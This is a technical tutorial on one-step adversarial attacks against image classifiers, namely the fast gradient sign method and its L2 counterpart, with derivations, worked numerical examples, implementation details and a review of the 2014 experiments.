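# One-step adversarial attacks: the fast gradient sign method and its L2 counterpart

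## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and the input gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, an attacker can add to a photograph a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly will give the altered version a different label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this to Inception v3, a large image classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

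One-step attacks make such inputs with very little computation. The attacker calculates once how the model's error responds to each part of the input, then moves the input as far as a size limit allows in the direction that should increase the error most. The best-known version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM limits how much each pixel value may change, while the related fast gradient method (FGM) limits the overall length of the change. Researchers use both to test models and, by training on the altered inputs, to make models harder to fool.

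### The loss and its input gradient

A classifier receives an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel intensities scaled between 0 and 1, and computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss is a single number that measures how badly this output fits the true label y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which is close to 0 when the true class has nearly all the probability, 0.69 when it has half, and 4.6 when it has 1%.

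Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts x to push the loss up. For that the attacker needs the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input coordinate, with the weights held fixed. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one coordinate rose a little. For cross-entropy, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

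$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

Following this vector lowers the score of the true class and raises the scores of the other classes, each weighted by its current probability. When $p_y$ is so close to 1 that floating-point arithmetic rounds it to 1, every entry of the vector is zero, and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, even if adversarial examples are nearby.

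Backpropagation computes the input gradient in one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass evaluates the network and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer, computing how strongly the loss depends on each stored value, until it reaches the input. Another method is to change one coordinate at a time, run the model again and record the change in the loss. This takes n + 1 runs for n coordinates, so a small colour image with 3,072 coordinates would need 3,073 runs, and the result would still be approximate.

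The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the example $f(x_1, x_2) = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at the point (2, 5). A single backward pass yields both derivatives, $1/x_1 + x_2 = 5.5$ and $x_1 - \cos x_2 \approx 1.72$. One pass is also enough for a function of three thousand variables. According to the survey, the whole gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as the function, and always less than six times as much. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives the English name of this result as the cheap gradient principle, which states that computing all n derivatives takes as much computation as evaluating the function, up to a constant factor.

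Ordinary training already does nearly all the computation needed for the input gradient. Its backward pass ends at the weights of the first layer, and *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) points out that one further step, from the first hidden layer to the input, gives the input gradient. An attack therefore takes about as much computation per example as one training pass. That can still be a lot for very large networks, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tries to avoid the backward pass by predicting the input gradient from values the forward pass has already produced.

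### Two ways to measure a small change

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the altered input is x + δ. The budget, ε, is the largest size of δ that the attacker may use, and "size" needs a definition. Two norms dominate work on images:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, regardless of how many coordinates change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so every changed coordinate uses some of the budget, and large changes use disproportionately more.

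The customary L-infinity and L2 budgets for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, allow perturbations of very different L2 lengths. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 coordinates. The L-infinity budget is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale used in image files. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by that amount has an L2 length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs that researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of about 6.1, while Croce and Hein test ImageNet models at an L2 budget of 3.

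An L2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image allows some perturbations that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids. For example, an attacker could use the whole L2 budget to shift a single colour value by half its range. The attacker could also change 254 coordinates, about 8 per cent of the image, by 8/255 each. Spread evenly over the image, the same budget moves each coordinate by only about 2.3/255, which is well below the L-infinity limit. An L-infinity budget allows a small change to every coordinate but no large change to any of them, whereas an L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change where the model is most sensitive. In general, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$ for an input with $d$ coordinates, so the range of possible L2 norms for a given L-infinity norm widens as images grow.

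A robustness figure for one norm therefore cannot be used as a figure for the other. *RobustBench* (2020) maintains separate CIFAR-10 leaderboards for the two norms. When *VanillaBench* (2026) used them, the L-infinity leaderboard at 8/255 held 98 models and the L2 leaderboard at 0.5 held 20, so there is much less evidence on L2.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A claim of robustness is hard to check unless it states which attacker it covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this statement a threat model and say it should specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The norm and the budget describe the capabilities.

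An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss on the true label. A targeted attack must make the model give a particular wrong label t, so the attacker lowers the loss computed with t as the correct label. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input.

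White-box access means the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient. With black-box access, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Real attackers often lack the weights, but researchers mostly assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse is not true.

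Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based threat models are "highly limited" and match real threats poorly. An attacker who can disguise a road sign, for example, has no reason to stay within a limit of 8/255. Carlini and colleagues still defend the norms because they are precise enough to allow careful work, and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. This argument reasonably supports using the norms to identify vulnerable models, but it gives much less assurance that a model which passes is robust to realistic attacks.

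### Robust accuracy, PGD and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Random noise is no substitute for an attack because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker would search for it deliberately. An attack can also miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

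Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common multi-step attack. It takes many small steps, recomputing the input gradient before each one and projecting the result back into the budget afterward. For L-infinity, the projection clips every coordinate to within ε of its original value. For L2, it scales δ down to length ε if δ is longer than that. The attack can start at the original input or at a random point inside the budget. A number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten steps.

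Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are versions of PGD with an adaptive step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

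Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without random components and found robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67 per cent accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD but 40.22 per cent against the full set of attacks. The cross-entropy gradient on that model had vanished in almost every coordinate because of the rounding problem described above, and rescaling the logits was enough to make the estimate much more accurate. The stronger test takes far more computation than a one-step attack, which needs a single gradient. An input that is still correctly classified at the end goes through about 1,000 forward and backward passes for the two PGD variants alone, since one runs for 100 iterations and the other for 100 against each of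 nine target classes.

### Training against an attacker, and what it cost in 2013

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

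Here S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and the expectation averages over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation that maximizes the model's loss on a given input, and the trainer then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs an attack on each batch of inputs and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered batch.

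If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no perturbation within the budget can change its label, whatever method an attacker uses. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network. Every attack returns some perturbation in S, and the loss at that perturbation is a lower bound on that maximum. Training against a weak attack may therefore reduce the loss on the perturbations that attack finds and leave others as harmful as before.

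A stronger attack takes more computation, and adversarial training runs the attack at every update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that training a WideResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD takes about four days on one Titan X graphics card.

The first attack on deep networks was costlier still. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were looking for the smallest change in L2 length that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label t. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they replaced it with an easier one, which Carlini and Wagner restate as

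$$\min_{x'} \; c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 + L(\theta, x', t) \quad \text{subject to } x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original, and the second favours changes that make the model assign the label t. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image changes too little to alter the label, and if c is too small, the label changes but the image is altered more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem for different values of c to find the one that gave the smallest successful change. For each value, they used a form of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within its valid range. L-BFGS is an iterative method that estimates a function's curvature from its gradients at successive points.

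The attack by Szegedy and colleagues worked on small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, then a leading photo classifier. The MNIST network still correctly classified about half of the digits covered in so much Gaussian noise that a person could hardly read them, but it misclassified every digit altered by the far fainter adversarial changes. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data, an effect known as transfer.

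Each L-BFGS iteration needs at least one gradient, each value of c needs many iterations, and the search over c multiplies the total. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that DeepFool, a later iterative attack, ran more than 30 times faster. The slowness hardly mattered for a single image, but training requires repeating the calculation for every image, and again as the weights change, because an example computed against earlier weights may no longer fool the current model. Szegedy and colleagues did train on adversarial examples in their 2013 work, but they kept a pool of them and replaced only part of it at a time. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, wrote that such training had not been practical because of the "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop". Their one-step method replaced this optimization with a single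 gradient computation.

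## The one-step rules for L-infinity and L2 budgets

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at their attack by replacing the loss near the input with a linear function, which is easy to maximise. Write g for the input gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. The first-order Taylor expansion of the loss around x is

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

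The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximize $g \cdot \delta$, the predicted gain in the loss, within the budget. The prediction is inexact because the expansion leaves out curvature. Its error shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero, but it may not be small at the budgets people use. The perturbation that maximizes $g \cdot \delta$ always uses the whole budget, since doubling δ doubles a positive gain.

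### Two budgets, two steps

An L-infinity budget sets a separate limit on each coordinate. Each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the others, so the attacker can maximise each term $g_i \delta_i$ on its own. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = \varepsilon$, and if $g_i$ is negative, it is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$. Putting the coordinates together gives

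$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. The sign function replaces each positive entry of $g$ with 1 and each negative entry with −1. The L1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

Under an L2 budget the coordinates share one allowance, and a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker cannot alter the length of g and has already fixed the length of δ at ε, which leaves only the angle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when δ points in the same direction as g, so

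$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_2 .$$

This is the fast gradient method. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, trace the formula to Miyato and colleagues and note that Kurakin and colleagues called it "Fast Gradient L2".

### A worked example

For an input with four coordinates and gradient g = (3, −4, 0, 12), the gradient's L1 norm is 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19 and its L2 norm is $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 0 + 144} = 13$.

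With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, FGSM gives δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1). The predicted gain is 0.1 × 19 = 1.9, and the perturbation has an L2 length of $0.1\sqrt{3} \approx 0.173$. With that length as its L2 budget, FGM gives δ ≈ (0.040, −0.053, 0, 0.160) and a predicted gain of 0.173 × 13 ≈ 2.25. This gain is larger, but the fourth coordinate moves by 0.160, which exceeds the L-infinity budget of 0.1.

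FGSM changes the first and fourth coordinates by the same amount, although the loss rises four times as fast along the fourth. This loses nothing under an L-infinity budget, because a smaller change to the first coordinate would not allow a larger change to the fourth. An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, so it is better to change each coordinate in proportion to its slope. FGM therefore puts 144/169, or 85 per cent, of the squared length into the fourth coordinate.

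The third coordinate has a slope of zero. Under the L-infinity budget, the attacker could change it by any amount between −0.1 and 0.1 without altering the predicted gain, so the sign step is one of many equally good steps. Under the L2 budget, any change to that coordinate would use up some of the allowed length without increasing the predicted gain.

The table also includes two other steps for comparison. One scales down the gradient until its largest entry equals the 0.1 cap, and the other changes only the steepest coordinate, by 0.173.

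| Step | Perturbation | Largest change | L2 length | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity budget 0.1 | (0.100, −0.100, 0, 0.100) | 0.100 | 0.173 | 1.90 |
| FGM, L2 budget 0.173 | (0.040, −0.053, 0, 0.160) | 0.160 | 0.173 | 2.25 |
| Gradient shrunk to fit the 0.1 cap | (0.025, −0.033, 0, 0.100) | 0.100 | 0.108 | 1.41 |
| Steepest coordinate only | (0, 0, 0, 0.173) | 0.173 | 0.173 | 2.08 |

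FGSM gives up the direction of steepest ascent in exchange for a longer step. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) writes the predicted gain as the product of the step's length, the gradient's length and the cosine of the angle between them. In the example, the sign step has a cosine of 0.84, so it achieves 84 per cent of the gain available to a perturbation of its length. The shrunken gradient has a cosine of 1 but is much shorter, because its first two coordinates are well below the cap. The sign step is 60 per cent longer, which more than makes up for its worse direction. According to Akhtar and Mian, Kurakin and colleagues also used the shrunken gradient, calling it "Fast Gradient L-infinity". It respects an L-infinity budget but is not the best linear step within it.

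For a real image, the difference between FGSM and FGM depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread across coordinates. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve centred on zero, the cosine between the two steps would be about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, and FGM's predicted gain would be about a quarter larger than FGSM's at the same L2 length. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, FGM's largest change to any coordinate would then typically be nearly four times the uniform change that FGSM makes.

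### The general rule for Lp budgets

Both steps are cases of one formula. For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm is $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and letting p grow without bound gives the L-infinity norm. Define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality then limits the dot product:

$$g \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p \, \|g\|_q \;\le\; \varepsilon \|g\|_q .$$

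No perturbation within the budget can have a larger predicted gain than $\varepsilon \|g\|_q$. To show that this bound is also achievable, it is enough to produce a perturbation that reaches it. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give one for any non-zero gradient:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(g_i) \, \frac{|g_i|^{\,q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}} .$$

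Multiplying each $\delta_i$ by $g_i and summing gives $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|^q / \|g\|_q^{q-1}$, which equals $\varepsilon \|g\|_q$. The perturbation also has exactly the permitted size, because $(q - 1)p = q$ and so the sum of $|\delta_i|^p$ is $\varepsilon^p \sum_i |g_i|^q / \|g\|_q^q = \varepsilon^p$.

The norm $\|g\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$, defined as the largest value of $v \cdot g$ over all vectors v with $\|v\|_p \le 1$. This is the largest predicted gain for a budget of 1. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) both derive the gain directly from this definition. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) had already derived the same family of steps with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for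 maximising a function under a constraint. Its exponent, 1/(p − 1), equals q − 1.

For an L-infinity budget, q is 1 and the exponent q − 1 is 0, so every non-zero $|g_i|$ becomes 1, only the signs remain, and the formula reduces to FGSM. For an L2 budget, q is 2 and the exponent is 1, so the entries keep their proportions and the formula reduces to FGM. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. As q goes to infinity, the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$, which moves in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. If several coordinates tie for the largest value, Roth and colleagues divide the budget equally among them, though any other division among them would give the same predicted gain. Lyu and colleagues print the L1 case without absolute values or a sign, so their formula, read literally, would choose the wrong coordinate whenever the steepest slope is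 negative.

Norms between L2 and L-infinity give intermediate steps. In the worked example, the fourth entry of the gradient is four times the first. The fourth coordinate moves four times as far as the first under an L2 budget, about 1.6 times as far under an L4 budget, and the same distance under an L-infinity budget.

PGD, the multi-step attack, can also produce these two steps. Roth and colleagues prove that as the gradient step before projection grows, the result approaches the one-step perturbation for the chosen norm. In the example, adding the gradient (3, −4, 0, 12) to the input exceeds both budgets. Clipping each coordinate of this change to within 0.1 gives exactly the FGSM perturbation, and scaling the change down to length 0.173 gives the FGM perturbation.

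### When the linear answer is exact

For some simple models, the perturbation that maximises the linear approximation also maximises the true loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this holds for FGSM on logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ be the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Its input gradient is a negative multiple of $yw$, so FGSM chooses $\delta = -\varepsilon y \operatorname{sign}(w)$ and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. No perturbation within the budget can lower it further. Since the loss rises as the margin falls, this perturbation raises the loss to its maximum, $\log(1 + e^{-m + \varepsilon \|w\|_1})$.

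Even when the perturbation is exact, as it is here, the linear approximation can badly mispredict how much the loss will rise. If the margin is 2 and the attack can lower it by 3, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.36. The loss actually rises by 1.19, from 0.13 to 1.31, because the loss curve steepens as the margin falls.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use the same shortcut for linear classifiers under a weighted L2 budget, which allows larger changes in some directions than in others. They replace the inner maximisation of adversarial training with a formula that subtracts the attacker's largest possible effect from the margin. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) applies Hölder's inequality to a problem without classes, in which a model compresses its input into a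 single number $\beta \cdot x$ and then reconstructs the input from that number. The perturbation affects the reconstruction error only through $\beta \cdot \delta$, so the attacker shifts the number by the largest possible amount, $\varepsilon \|\beta\|_q$, in whichever direction increases the error.

These exact solutions all rely on the perturbation acting through one linear score. Lyu and colleagues note that the problem becomes hard even for linear regression with a matrix of weights, because the attacker has to maximise a convex function of the perturbation. A linear classifier with three or more classes raises a similar difficulty. Its cross-entropy gradient weights the classes by their current probabilities, which change as the input moves, so the best direction at the starting point may not be the best one for the full step. In a deep network the logits are also nonlinear in the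 input, so neither rule is guaranteed to give the best perturbation.

### The unnormalised gradient and a missing sign

*Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) proposed the fast gradient value method, which uses the raw gradient as the perturbation, δ = g. This perturbation has the same direction as FGM's, but its length is the gradient's length. In the worked example that length is 13, or 75 times the L2 budget. For another input it could be far below the budget.

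Multiplying the raw gradient by a fixed constant would produce a step whose length varies with the gradient's. The cross-entropy gradient tends to shrink as a model grows more confident, so this step would change confidently classified images the least. Averaging the loss over a batch of 100 images instead of summing it would also make every input gradient, and therefore the step, 100 times smaller. FGSM and FGM give the same perturbation whether the loss is averaged or summed, because scaling the gradient by a positive factor changes neither its signs nor its direction.

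Rozsa and colleagues used the raw gradient only for the direction of the step and searched for its length. They moved the image along the gradient with increasing step sizes until the label changed, then used a binary search to find the smallest step that still changed it. All their images kept whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. FGM instead starts with a fixed budget and may not change the label.

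In Rozsa and colleagues' images, the sign perturbations covered almost the entire picture, including the background, while the gradient perturbations concentrated on fewer areas. On MNIST digits, the sign method needed a noticeably smaller maximum pixel change. The gradient method still scored better on perceptual similarity, a measure the researchers devised that aligns the original and perturbed images and compares their local brightness, contrast and structure. Which method is preferable therefore depends on how one measures visibility. For a photograph of a goldfish, both methods made the classifier GoogLeNet choose a wrong label, but only with changes too visible, by the similarity score, to meet the researchers' criterion for an adversarial image.

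Some published descriptions confuse the raw gradient with the sign method. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe a collection of attack code. Under the name "fast gradient sign method" they print

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \, \nabla_x J ,$$

where J is the loss, and the sign is missing. With ε = 0.1, this formula would change the example by (0.3, −0.4, 0, 1.2), and the last entry is twelve times the L-infinity limit. For an image whose gradient entries are all around 0.001, it would change each pixel by only 0.0001. Papernot and colleagues recommend that researchers report ε with their results, but ε is a limit on the change to each pixel only if the sign is there.

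The 2014 paper itself has the opposite omission. For linear models, Goodfellow and colleagues give the best perturbation as sign(w) without ε, although the increase they calculate from it includes ε. Their formula for neural networks includes both the sign and ε. The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples*, by Yuan, He and colleagues, gives the sign formula with ε for FGSM and the bare gradient for the fast gradient value method, and notes that the latter does not constrain individual pixels.

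### Running the attack

For an image x with label y, pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget ε, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on x and compute the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$.
2. Backpropagate to the input, with the weights held fixed, to get g.
3. Set $\delta = \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(g)$ for an L-infinity budget, or $\delta = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$ for an L2 budget.
4. Clip every coordinate of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
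5. Run the model on the clipped image and check the label.

For a batch, step 3 divides each image's gradient by its own L2 norm. Dividing all the gradients by one shared norm would give most of the perturbation to the images with the largest gradients. An attacker who does not know the true label can use the model's prediction as y, which gives the same step whenever the prediction is correct.

**Targeted attacks.** The targeted step moves against the gradient of the loss for the chosen class t:

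$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

The L2 version subtracts the normalised gradient instead. Yuan and colleagues refer to the sign version as the "one-step target class method". According to Akhtar and Mian, Kurakin and colleagues chose the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability as the target t. A random class also works, though the mistake may be less interesting, such as confusing one dog breed with another.

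With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, because lowering one class's probability raises the other's. With more classes, they usually differ. When the model is almost certain of the true class $y$, the targeted direction is close to $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$, which raises the target's logit and lowers the true class's logit. The untargeted gradient raises the logits of all the wrong classes in proportion to their current probabilities.

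Clipping keeps pixel values within the valid range, so a white pixel cannot become brighter. It never makes a perturbation larger, so the result stays within the budget, but it can reduce the predicted gain. Suppose that in the worked example the fourth coordinate is already at 1 and the others are at 0.5. After clipping, the FGSM perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), with a predicted gain of 0.7. No allowed perturbation has a larger predicted gain, because each coordinate has its own limit.

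FGM does worse after clipping. Its step becomes (0.040, −0.053, 0, 0), which uses 0.067 of the permitted length of 0.173 and has a predicted gain of 0.33. Using the full length on the first two coordinates would raise the predicted gain to 0.87. To get the best L2 step, an attacker must therefore redistribute the length that clipping removes.

Image files store colour values in whole steps of 1/255. If ε is a whole number of these steps, such as 8/255, FGSM moves each pixel from one storable value to another, so saving the image loses nothing. Most FGM changes fall between storable values, so saving the image rounds them. With the customary L2 budget for CIFAR-10, a typical change is only about two steps, and this rounding erases any change below half a step. An attack that works on unrounded values may therefore fail on the saved image. Papernot and colleagues warn that some perturbations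 fool a model that accepts 32-bit inputs but are too small for an 8-bit image to store.

The size of the perturbation that ε allows depends on how the input is scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 for GoogLeNet, which they described as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step is 1/255, or about 0.004, so ε = 0.007 would allow a larger change there. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used ε = 0.1 on images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, which makes it hard to compare with today's budget of 8/255.

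Many models subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation s before the first layer. If the attacker computes the gradient after this conversion, an L-infinity budget of ε in pixel units becomes ε/s, which may differ between channels. For example, with s = 0.25, 8/255 becomes about 0.125. The gradient's signs do not change, so rescaling ε channel by channel is enough for FGSM. For FGM, the direction also changes if s differs between channels, because the gradient in the converted units is s times the pixel gradient. Following it then amounts to using a weighted L2 budget like that of Tanner and colleagues. The simplest solution is to treat the conversion as the model's first layer and take the gradient with respect to the original pixels.

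L2 budgets also need adjusting when images differ in size. Lyu and colleagues used a budget of 1 for MNIST, which has 784 coordinates per image, and about 2 for CIFAR-10, which has 3072, because $\sqrt{3072/784} \approx 2$. This keeps the typical change per coordinate the same. An L-infinity budget needs no correction, since it already applies to each coordinate.

**Zero and vanishing gradients.** Lyu and colleagues define sign(0) as 0, so FGSM doesn't change a coordinate whose slope is zero. If the whole gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the input unchanged and FGM divides zero by zero. Programmers can prevent the division by zero by adding a small constant to the norm, but the constant must be much smaller than any nonzero gradient norm they expect. With a gradient of length $10^{-10}$ and a constant of $10^{-8}$, FGM would use only about 1 per cent of its budget.

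Lengths that small can occur when a model is very confident. Lyu and colleagues write the cross-entropy gradient as the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities multiplied by the derivatives of the logits. If the model gives the true class a probability of 99.9 per cent, no entry of that difference is larger than 0.001 in magnitude. In exact arithmetic, the small scale does not affect FGSM or FGM, since both discard the gradient's scale.

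Lyu and colleagues applied FGM to MNIST digits with perturbations of length 10, ten times their usual budget, to make the effect visible. A 2 began to look like a 7, a 3 like an 8 and a 6 like a 5, while 0, 1 and 9 stayed clear. Every digit received a perturbation of the same length, because FGM divides the gradient by its norm. Lyu and colleagues seem to overlook this when they attribute the clear digits to confident predictions, for which the difference in probabilities, and so the gradient, is small. Their explanation of the altered digits is more convincing because it concerns the perturbation's direction. They argue that when a model gives two classes similar probabilities, the gradient erases features of the correct class and adds features of the other.

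When the model is extremely confident, a computer can round the gradient to zero, which loses its direction as well as its length. The attacker can avoid this by rescaling the logits or by replacing cross-entropy with a wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit, whose gradient does not contain the vanishing factor. A targeted step also avoids the problem, because the loss for a class to which the model assigns almost no probability still has a large gradient with respect to the logits.

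## Why a single gradient step is often enough

For a deep network, nothing guarantees that the FGSM or FGM step will raise the loss much, yet one step often changes the label. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by arguing that networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that deep networks, because they are highly non-linear, can have tiny, improbable pockets of adversarial examples, which lie as densely among ordinary images as the rational numbers lie among the reals. If that were right, an attacker would have to search carefully for a pocket, and a single straight step would usually miss.

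### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a single linear score, $w \cdot x$, and build their argument on three premises:

1. A sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its input, which for an 8-bit image is 1/255 of the brightness range.
2. The score is a weighted sum, and the sign step makes all n of its terms push the same way. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn.
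3. Deep networks behave almost linearly near their inputs, so the same reasoning applies to them, with the gradient in place of w.

The largest change to any coordinate is ε regardless of the number of coordinates, n, but the shift in the score grows with n. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each coordinate contributes only about 0.0003, but together they shift the score by about 0.96.

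Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each coordinate moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017. This is 55 times smaller than the shift from the FGSM perturbation, although the noise has the same L-infinity and L2 norms. A classifier can therefore tolerate substantial noise and still fail against a much smaller perturbation aligned with its weights.

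Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on the score the image started with. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, the attack cuts the odds of the correct class by a factor of 2.6. A prediction made with 70 per cent confidence drops to 47 per cent and flips, but one made with 99 per cent confidence only drops to 97 per cent. In general, FGSM changes the label of a two-class linear classifier with score s when

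$$\varepsilon > \frac{|s|}{\|w\|_1} .$$

Goodfellow and colleagues support the third premise by pointing to how people design networks. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero and passes positive ones through unchanged, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Designers chose such units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Even networks of S-shaped sigmoid units usually need careful tuning to keep the units in their nearly straight middle range.

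### The 2014 experiments

If networks are close to linear, an attack derived from a linear model should damage them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on several kinds of model:

| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
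| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

They also changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, a change too faint to see.

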